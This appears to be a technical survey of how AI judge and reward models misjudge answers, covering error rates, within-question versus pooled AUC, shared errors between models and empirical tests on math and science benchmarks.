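# When judge models score wrong answers above correct ones: false positives, false negatives and how to detect them

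## What judge models score, and how their errors are counted

A judge model is an AI model that scores or gives a verdict on the answers of other models, which are called generators. Judge models exist because there are far more answers than people have time to read, and many questions have no answer key that a simple program could check against. Developers use the scores to rank and evaluate models, to reward a generator during training, and to pick the best of several candidate answers (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, *JudgeBench*, 2025). A project can use one judge for two of these jobs. *MatrixReward* (2026), which trains a small language model on open-ended requests, uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both to supply the training reward and to score the four benchmarks that measure the result. If that judge favors something other than quality, the bias can raise both the reward and the reported result.

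Using a judge model depends on good answers getting high scores, and sometimes they don't. A judge may accept a flawed argument, or reject a correct one because it takes an unexpected route. These errors need careful counting because "correct" has two meanings, and because a judge can score well on the usual statistics even if it mostly ranks worse answers above better ones within each question.

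### Reward models, process reward models and generative judges

A reward model reads a question and one answer and outputs a single number. To build one, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. They then collect pairs of answers to the same question, in each of which a person or another model preferred one, and adjust the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula behind the most common kind, the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, then

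P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises that chance to 88%. Scoring takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the finished text, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out. The outcome reward model, a close relative, learns from single answers labeled "right" or "wrong" and outputs the probability that the final answer is right.

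A process reward model scores every step of a solution. The idea became prominent with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number per solution, which Lightman and colleagues did by multiplying them. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists other rules, which use the lowest step score, the last one or the average.

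The rule for combining step scores can decide which answer ranks first. Suppose a solution with a faulty third step gets step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and a sound solution gets 0.7 on all four steps. The sound solution ranks first by product (0.24 against 0.15) and by minimum (0.7 against 0.2), but the faulty one ranks first by average (0.73 against 0.70) and by last score (0.9 against 0.7).

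The choice of rule depends on what the step scores mean. Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, and others estimate the chance that a solution will reach the right final answer from that step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the first meaning and notes that the literature uses the same name for both.

 

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a solution's step scores should be combined by taking their product or minimum if each one measures whether that step is correct. If the scores instead predict whether the final answer will be correct, the last score is the better summary because it already takes all the earlier steps into account. The paper's experiments support this.

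A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. Developers either prompt an ordinary language model to do this or train one to do it. Some prompts omit the written assessment. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, a language model reads a question, a research report and one rubric criterion, and returns only a whole number from 0 to 4, which the training code divides by 4.

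These kinds overlap. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one generative judge to give a yes or no on the final answer, a second to give a verdict on each step, and a third to write out its reasons before each step's verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) therefore sorts reward models separately by architecture, by how much text each score covers, and by what the score means.

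### Why a preference score is not a correctness score

A preference score is the number a judge gives an answer, where higher means preferred. The grounds for the preference are usually left unspecified. Lambert reprints an influential 2023 prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, that has the judge decide which of two assistants answers the question "better". The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, without telling the judge to put accuracy first. Reward models trained on people's choices learn a similar mix of criteria, but without an explicit list. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) notes that real preferences often involve both subjective quality and objective correctness, and tests its models for the two on separate benchmarks.

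Tan and colleagues propose ranking answers first by whether they follow the instruction, then by correctness, and last by style. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" ranks above "1+1=2", because the latter is true but doesn't answer the question. On hard questions, the people who supply the preferences often cannot check correctness in the time they have. They may then favour the longer or more plausible answer, and a judge trained on their choices would learn to do the same.

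A second, more mathematical reason is that the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores, and the two answers in a training pair always share a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one question therefore leaves every preference probability unchanged. So nothing in this training makes an 8 on one question mean the same as an 8 on another.

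To focus a judge more on correctness, developers can train it on pairs in which the preferred answer is the correct one, or write a stricter prompt. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) allows full marks only if every step is correct and justified and the proof has no gaps. The judge's score is still an estimate of correctness, and a preference score can be a poor one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that even on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, a non-trivial fraction of correct answers scored below wrong answers to the same question.

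### The right answer and the valid argument

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the standard for a correct solution. Under one standard, a solution is correct if its final answer matches the key. Under the other, it is correct if its argument is valid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. The solution meets the first standard because 1/4 is the right answer, but it fails the second because the method is invalid.

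If a judge accepts this solution, it is correct by the final-answer standard but has produced a false positive by the validity standard. If it rejects the solution, it has produced a false negative by the first standard but is correct by the second. Gupta and Joshi (2026) remark in *Checking the Checkers* that taking final-answer correctness as the target "is already a choice". Lightman and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that automatic grading by final answer mislabels solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and outcome reward models learn from those labels.

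The gap between the standards depends on how strictly one reads "valid". In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) took 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 hard physics questions and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. They found 130 solutions with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but an error in the working. A judge that compared final answers with a perfect key would make no mistakes if only the final answer counted, but it would accept 24 of the 107 faulty solutions (22%) if any false step made a solution invalid.

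Most of those 24 errors had little effect. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were corrected before the end, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that could not change the requested answer. Only two made the argument invalid. One of these was in a solution to a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin moves up or down when a mute sits on the bridge. The solution gave the correct answer, "down", but justified it by a decrease in amplitude, when the actual reason is that the mute adds mass.

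Other researchers use different rules for which errors count. Mang and colleagues count errors that don't affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let their annotators disregard such errors if they are minor. A figure for "invalid arguments accepted" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the graders followed.

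The final-answer standard is easier to apply, but it depends on a correct answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or unphysical. Proofs often have no separate final answer to compare, so validity is the only standard that can be applied to them.

### Eight answers to two questions

Once the standard is settled, errors can be counted. For example, a judge might score four answers to each of two questions on a scale of 1 to 10 and accept every answer that scores at or above a threshold of 6.

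| Question | Truth | Score | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 9 | accept | true positive |
| 1 | correct | 8 | accept | true positive |
| 1 | correct | 8 | accept | true positive |
| 1 | wrong | 9 | accept | false positive |
| 2 | correct | 4 | reject | false negative |
| 2 | wrong | 5 | reject | true negative |
| 2 | wrong | 3 | reject | true negative |
| 2 | wrong | 5 | reject | true negative |

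Six of the eight verdicts are right, an accuracy of 75%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, here 1 of 4. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects, also 1 of 4. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, here 3 of 4, and equals one minus the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi also use the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This is 0.5 here and would be 0 for a judge that accepted answers at random.

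The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how many of the judged answers are correct, as well as on the judge's error rates. In the table, where half the answers are correct, the false positive rate and the share of accepted answers that are wrong are both 25%. If a judge with the same two rates scored 1,000 answers of which only 100 were correct, it would accept 75 correct answers and 225 wrong ones, so 75% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

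Some papers define "false positive" and "false negative" differently. Wang and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution with a right answer and a flawed path, however a judge scores it, and they calculate the rate as a share of all solutions with right answers. That method gives 16% (24 of 154) for the physics data, whereas the calculation above gave 22% for the same 24 solutions. Yeadon and colleagues count a flagged error as a positive, so an undetected error, which is a false positive in this report, is a false negative in their paper.

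All these rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 9, the judge accepts one correct answer and one wrong one, and at 5 it accepts three of each. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

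The table has four correct and four wrong answers, so there are 16 pairs to compare. The correct 9 beats three wrong answers and ties with the wrong 9, for 3.5 points. The two correct 8s each beat three wrong answers, for 6 points. The correct 4 beats only the 3, for 1 point. The total is 10.5 out of 16, a pooled AUC of 0.66, which makes the judge look mediocre but useful.

The within-question AUC compares only answers to the same question. Question 1 has three pairs, one for each correct answer and the single wrong answer. One correct answer ties with the wrong one at 9, and the other two score lower, at 8. Question 2 also has three pairs, in which the correct answer's 4 is lower than two wrong answers' 5s and higher than the third's 3. Four of the six pairs are therefore inversions, in which the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. With the tie counted as half, the within-question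 AUC is 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25, well below chance.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the AUC for each question and then averages the results. It leaves out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they have no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. The average here is also 0.25, because each of the two questions has three such pairs.

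The gap between 0.66 and 0.25 comes from the ten pairs that compare answers to different questions, which contribute 9 of the 10.5 points. The judge's scores average 8.5 on question 1 and 4.25 on question 2. Question 1 is the easier one, with three of its four answers correct. The scores therefore follow how easy the question is, and that alone makes them correlate with correctness across the whole table. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) gives the general algebra. The pattern is also plausible, since *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges recognise correct answers more reliably on easier problems.

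Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the level of each question's scores, so the pooled AUC can change while the ranking within each question stays the same. Subtracting 5 from every score on question 1 leaves the within-question AUC at 0.25 and the training loss unchanged, but it lowers the pooled AUC from 0.66 to 0.25. A threshold of 6 then rejects all eight answers.

Someone who keeps every answer above a fixed score, across many questions, needs the pooled rates at that threshold. For picking the best answer to each question, the order of scores within the question matters instead, and here this judge does worse than picking at random. On question 1, a correct answer and a wrong one tie for the top score, and on question 2 both top answers are wrong. Picking the highest score, with a coin toss for ties, therefore yields a correct answer 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

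## Theory: when a score can separate correct answers from wrong ones

A judge can rank wrong answers above correct ones because it learned to prefer something other than correctness, or because it doesn't know the answer. Simple models describe both cases and show when scores reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones.

### What preference data leave open

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 to rank objects from paired comparisons. They gave each object a positive strength w and set the probability that object 1 beats object 2 to w₁ / (w₁ + w₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the object's score, turns this probability into the logistic function of r₁ − r₂, the form that reward models use. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) notes that adding the same number to every score does not change any of the probabilities.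 Statisticians therefore impose an extra condition, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, to fix their values.

As already mentioned, reward models have this freedom separately for each question. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the usual training loss as the average over all pairs of

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where x is the question, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and σ the logistic function. A number added to both scores cancels out of the difference, so the loss stays the same.

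The data therefore don't determine which score separates correct answers from wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for any use that needs a probability. This step requires answers already known to be correct or wrong.

Score differences within a question can also mislead. Suppose that correctness adds 1.0 to an answer's score and each unit of polish adds 0.8. Between equally polished answers, the correct one is the favourite 73% of the time. A wrong answer with 1.5 more units of polish gains 1.2 and loses 1.0, so it leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of comparisons. (Studies of training data, covered later, look at where a taste for polish comes from.)

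More data of the same kind would not help, because a reward model that perfectly fits these choices reproduces the inversion. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Such a preference still reverses the ranking of two answers whenever it outweighs their difference in the quality people meant to reward.

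How often a wrong answer scores above a correct one depends on how polished each is. Suppose the difference in polish between a wrong and a correct answer is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. If the two are equally polished on average, the wrong answer scores higher in 11% of pairs, for a within-question AUC of 0.89. If wrong answers average 1.5 units more polish, they score higher in 60% of pairs and the AUC falls to 0.40, even though the scoring rule is the same. A judge that does well on one generator's answers can therefore do badly on those of a generator whose wrong answers are more polished.

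### A judge that solves the question itself

Even a judge that scores only correctness has to determine which answers are correct. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model a judge with no reference solution or rubric. They studied systems that improve an AI agent by rewriting its instructions and keeping a revision only if it raises a score. The score normally comes from an answer key, and they wanted to know when a judge could replace the key.

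In their model, the judge works out its own answer to the question and approves any answer that matches it. The model makes these assumptions:

- The judge's own answer is correct with probability c, its competence, and does not depend on the answer it is grading.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers.
- The score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

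To get the AUC, take one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. The judge's own answer matches the correct one with probability c. Call the probability that it matches the wrong one s, the shared-error rate. If it matches neither, the two answers tie at 0, and a tie counts half. So

AUC = c + (1 − c − s)/2 = (1 + c − s)/2.

Under the assumptions, the judge errs with probability 1 − c and spreads its errors over k − 1 answers, so s = (1 − c)/(k − 1). Substituting gives

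AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

The AUC exceeds 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k, the competence of a judge that guesses. With four options, the judge must solve more than a quarter of the questions. With free-text answers, two independent mistakes almost never match, so k is effectively unlimited and the formula becomes (1 + c)/2.

A judge with c = 0.4 on four-option questions has s = 0.6/3 = 0.2 and an AUC of 0.60 if its errors are independent of the generator's. If the shared-error rate s is 0.55 instead, the AUC falls to 0.425. The judge then accepts 40% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, so wrong answers tend to outrank correct ones even though its competence is well above 1/k. In both cases it rejects 60% of correct answers, because it rejects any answer that differs from its own.

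Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound on the AUC. Random noise in the scores moves the AUC towards 0.5 but never past it. Extra shared errors can push it below 0.5. Competence above 1/k is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a judge of this kind to be useful.

### How often models share their errors

A shared-error rate of 0.55 is high but possible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if errors were random.

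With this average, the model above gives the judge with c = 0.4 a shared-error rate of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. A judge with a competence between 25% and 37.5% would exceed the 1/k threshold and still rank wrong answers higher on average. For the shared-error rate to reach 0.55, the judge and generator would have to agree on 92% of the judge's mistakes. Two closely related Llama models in the study agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

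Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers it marked wrong when its own answer was wrong. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so a more accurate judge may improve scoring less than its accuracy suggests.

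Models sometimes make the same error because they share a convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on a wrong answer to 4 of 198 science questions. In one case, all four gave an energy of 1900 kJ/mol, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. The key was arguably at fault, but a convention like this repeatedly produces the same "wrong" answer, so the assumption that free-text mistakes rarely coincide fails.

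Choosing a judge from a different model family helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true or false claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

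If one judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and up to 5% when their errors are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's answers, and the researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

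### How difficulty inflates the pooled AUC

The formula describes a single question. When we pool answers to different questions, the scores also partly follow how easy each question is, as they did in the earlier table of eight answers.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 80% of the generator's answers correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct. Without reading the answers, a judge could give 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one. It would accept 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, for a pooled AUC of 0.80. Its within-question AUC would be 0.50, because all answers to the same question get the same score.

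The effect also inflates the pooled AUC of judges that do read the answers. If a judge's competence on free-text questions is 0.8 on the easy half and 0.2 on the hard half, the model gives a within-question AUC of 0.75 and a pooled AUC of 0.84. Chen and colleagues show that the bias is upward whenever the same questions are hard for both judge and generator and the generator's accuracy is below (k − 1)/k, or 75% with four options.

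### The test on three tasks

To test the model, Chen and colleagues ran a program that revised the instructions of Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Claude Sonnet, a larger one, scored Haiku's answers, but an answer key decided which revisions to keep. The answers were therefore realistic, and the judge's scores did not influence them. The tasks were research mathematics with five options (210 answers), factual questions with free-text answers (360), and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options (198). The researchers also tested Haiku as a judge on two of the tasks, and they measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself.

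| Task | Judge | Competence | Upper bound on AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

On research mathematics, Sonnet's competence was close to 0.2, the level of a guesser, and its scores were no use for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On factual questions its scores were useful, though less so than one would infer from the pooled AUC of 0.855. The GPQA run had only one answer per question, so it has no within-question AUC.

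Haiku's result on factual questions is well below its bound. It solved more of the questions than Sonnet but was the worse judge. Shared errors could explain this, because it was grading Haiku's answers. In the formula, its AUC corresponds to a shared-error rate of 0.37, compared with 0.10 for Sonnet. Noisier scoring could also produce the same gap.

Haiku exceeded the bound on GPQA. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations: the pooled AUC is inflated, and a judge may solve a question more easily when it can see a worked answer. For the second explanation to be enough on its own, Haiku's competence while grading would have to be 0.69. The paper suggests 0.66, which would raise the bound only to 0.77. The second explanation also makes the bound hard to refute, because a judge that exceeds it may have been more competent while grading than its solving test showed.

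The researchers repeated the measurements with four judges from other developers, using only pooled AUCs. On mathematics, the judges solved 8–21% of the questions and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33–80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. These results broadly support the model, but the observed AUC exceeds the formula's bound in 4 of the 12 combinations of judge and task. Two of those four are on factual questions, where an inflation as large as Sonnet's 0.12 would account for the excess. The paper calls the mathematics results near-random, but two of them, 0.31 and 0.32, are far enough below 0.5 to suggest a preference for wrong answers.

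Published benchmark scores can overstate a judge's competence. On GPQA, Sonnet's accuracy was 84% on the questions it finished, but 63% when unfinished attempts counted as failures. Its accuracy was 55% on a similar set of newer questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

In a small follow-up study, judges decided which revisions to the instructions to keep. On mathematics, using a judge with a within-question AUC of 0.425 led to instructions that scored 0.238 on held-out questions. The score was 0.350 when revisions were accepted at random and 0.363 when they were accepted using the answer key. The score ranges for the judge and for random acceptance did not overlap, but each had only two runs.

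On factual questions, a judge's AUC was informative about the type of mistake it made but did not predict the final score. A judge with an AUC of 0.735 never accepted a harmful revision, although it rejected 44% of the helpful ones. A second judge, with an AUC of 0.620 and a confidence interval that included 0.5, had a false-accept rate of 33%. The first judge's final score was 0.825, the second's was 0.842, and the random gate's was 0.875. With three runs each, the differences in final score may be noise.

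### Does checking require solving?

The model's main assumption is that a judge without a reference has to solve the question. An obvious objection is that checking is often easier than solving, which *Variation in Verification* calls "verification asymmetry". *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example that picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the argument for chains of deductions, where a solver has to find a chain that leads to the conclusion but a checker only has to test each step of the chain it receives.

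Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. They consider an implicit reward model, which uses one network for both jobs. Its score for an answer is

β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of generating the answer before and after training, and β is a fixed positive number. One might expect such a model to need the ability to produce correct answers before it could score them highly.

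The proof constructs a counterexample. It multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), leaves the wrong answers unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The rescaling shifts all scores for the question equally, so every correct answer scores exactly δ above every wrong one. The chance of generating a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With β = 1 and δ = 2, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that started with one correct answer per million tries would still produce fewer than eight per million, even though it would rank every correct answer above every wrong one.

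The theorem shows that such a model exists, but does not show that training would find one, and its construction starts from the full set of correct answers. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. It ranked a real cycle above a false one in 99.3% of new pairs, but could not generate any correct cycles.

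To check a Hamiltonian cycle, a judge only has to confirm that each step follows an existing link and that no point repeats. The theorem and experiment show that checking an answer doesn't always require solving the problem, but they don't help a judge that sees only a final answer and knows no such rule for checking it. Chen and colleagues apply their model only to questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence, and agree that checking is easier when the judge only needs to test the units or one proof step.

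Many questions have no quick test of the whole answer. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the vast majority of open mathematical problems require a general proof rather than an object that a program could check. A judge can still check a proof step by step, but its chance of making a mistake grows with the number of steps. If it has an independent 98% chance of passing each valid step, it passes a valid 20-step proof only 67% of the time.

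Checking an answer can be harder than generating one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a generator needs to find only one correct answer, so its task gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. A judge may have to decide borderline cases that the generator can avoid. This depends on the question, since some questions have endless correct answers that are easy to check, such as a request for an odd number.

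Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and they consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The comparison is less favourable to checking than it looks, because a judge that approved every step would already have a grading accuracy equal to the share of correct steps.

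In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 12 models solve questions and also choose between a correct and a wrong answer to each one. Models that were better at solving the questions were generally better judges. Giving the judges the true answer raised their average accuracy from 60–82% to 83–97%, which suggests that not knowing the answer was a major obstacle. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also finds that judges do better on questions they can answer.

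The models in the study by Sun and colleagues misjudged 14–37% of the questions they could solve. One model correctly worked out that the answer was 10, but when judging it preferred an answer of 4 and criticised the one that gave 10. Such errors are evidence against the assumption that a judge consistently applies its own solution, but they are compatible with treating the formula as an upper bound.

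The same data allow a more direct test. A judge that only compares answers with its own should do no better than chance on questions it gets wrong, because its answer matches either the wrong candidate or neither. The paper's figures imply that RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B, one of the strongest judges, chose correctly on about 48% of the GPQA questions it had failed to solve. The figure was about 58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH figure rests on only a few dozen questions, and the judge may have failed some questions that it can usually solve. Even so, the latent-solver model seems to describe the science questions much better than the mathematics problems, where a judge can check the working.

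### What a judge's approval is worth

When correct answers are rare, most of the answers a judge accepts can be wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. In general, if a share b of all answers is correct, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, it accepts 45 correct and 10 wrong answers out of every 100, so an accepted answer is correct 82% of the time. If only one answer in 20 is correct, it accepts 4.5 correct and 19 wrong ones, and the figure drops to 19%. To get back to 82%, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 20% to about 1%.

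This calculation holds the judge's error rates fixed, but tests against known answers show that they can change with question difficulty and generator strength.

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's built-in judge passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The remaining 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem.

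The researchers report no grades for the 488 responses that the judge did not pass, so the judge's exact error rates are unknown. By the standard of technical correctness, its false positive rate was at least 22%, which is the rate if all 488 were wrong.

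## Judges tested against known answers

The simplest way to measure a judge's errors is to test it on questions with an answer key. Researchers collect answers from one or more generators, label each one correct or incorrect using the key, and count how often the judge disagrees with the label. Most judges in the published tests date from 2024 and 2025 and are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their error patterns are more likely to carry over to current judges than their exact error rates.

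### Wrong solutions that outscore the worked solution

In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K to decide which to use for choosing training examples. A language model wrote a solution to each problem, and each reward model scored both that solution and the dataset's worked solution. The researchers then counted the problems on which the language model's solution was wrong but scored higher.

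Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the most reliable candidate, scored a wrong answer above a correct one on 3.1–4.8% of problems, depending on which model had written the solutions. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did so on just over 12%. The researchers chose the Nemotron model and tested it again on 4,919 problems from MetaMathQA, a larger collection, where it made the same error on 136 (2.8%).

These percentages look small partly because they cover all problems, including the many that the generator solved. A correct solution can't produce this error. The GSM8K counts also give a more informative figure, the share of wrong solutions that outscored the worked one:

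| Reward model | Generator | Wrong solutions | Scored above the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | Llama-3.2-3B | 274 | 41 (15%) |
| Nemotron-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 216 | 43 (20%) |
| Skywork-27B | Llama-3.2-3B | 279 | 160 (57%) |
| Skywork-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 239 | 161 (67%) |
| Skywork-27B, version 0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 214 | 68 (32%) |

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. The fourth candidate, the reward model URM-LLama-3.1-8B, made the error on 7.2% of all problems when Mistral-7B wrote the solutions and on 6.1% when Gemma-2-9B did. But when only wrong solutions are counted, the error rate was higher for Gemma. The reward model scored 52% of Gemma's 153 wrong solutions above the worked solution, compared with 13% of Mistral's 752.

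Skywork's results probably reflect style as well as correctness. Skywork also scored 97% of the correct model-written solutions above GSM8K's worked solutions, compared with about 62% for Nemotron on the same two generators. The worked solutions are short and written by people, so Skywork may have scored the model-written ones higher for their fuller style. If so, the test overstates how often Skywork would score a wrong model-written solution above a correct one in the same style.

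*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* avoids this problem by comparing a single generator's answers with each other. For each GSM8K question, the researchers sampled several answers, marked each one correct or wrong by its final number, and paired a random correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. The wrong answer scored higher often enough that they kept only pairs where the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher.

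Even after this filter, correct answers averaged about 25 and wrong answers about 15, but their scores overlapped heavily. Every remaining correct answer outscored the wrong answer it was paired with, so the overlap must come from differences between questions. A fixed threshold would therefore still misclassify some of these answers.

### Hard questions and strong generators

*Variation in Verification* shows how a generative judge's error rates depend on the question, the model that answered it, and the judge's ability. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks 64 times. Of these questions, 2,347 were mathematics problems, 1,196 came from MMLU-Pro, and 901 tested reasoning in ordinary language.

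Each of the 15 models then judged a sample of every model's answers, with eight answers per question, half of them correct where possible. The judge had no reference solution. It wrote an assessment that ended with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models on it.

Judges rejected a larger share of correct answers as questions got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that the false negative rate in this study was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of questions and 49.0% on the hardest. The false positive rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

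To find out why, the researchers sampled GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each of four levels of difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each assessment contained GPT-4o's own attempt at the question and whether that attempt had a mistake. On hard questions, 39.1% of the assessments that rejected a correct answer contained such a mistake.

In one example, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. GPT-4o first counted two favourable outcomes out of six, but then treated only one particular ball as favourable, arrived at 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

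Such cases fit the latent-solver model, in which a judge rejects any answer that differs from its own. But they make up only 39.1% of the wrongful rejections, so most remain unexplained. In some, GPT-4o may have objected to a valid step, and GPT-4.1-mini may have missed mistakes in others. It would also help to know how often the assessments contained a solving mistake when GPT-4o accepted the correct answer.

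The generator's strength affected judges' verdicts on wrong answers more than on correct ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for answers by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subject areas. They usually accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and that share rose somewhat with the generator's strength.

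Differences in the questions can't easily explain this trend, because the comparison used only questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. The researchers attribute it to the kinds of mistakes the generators made. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of these flaws in stronger generators' answers.

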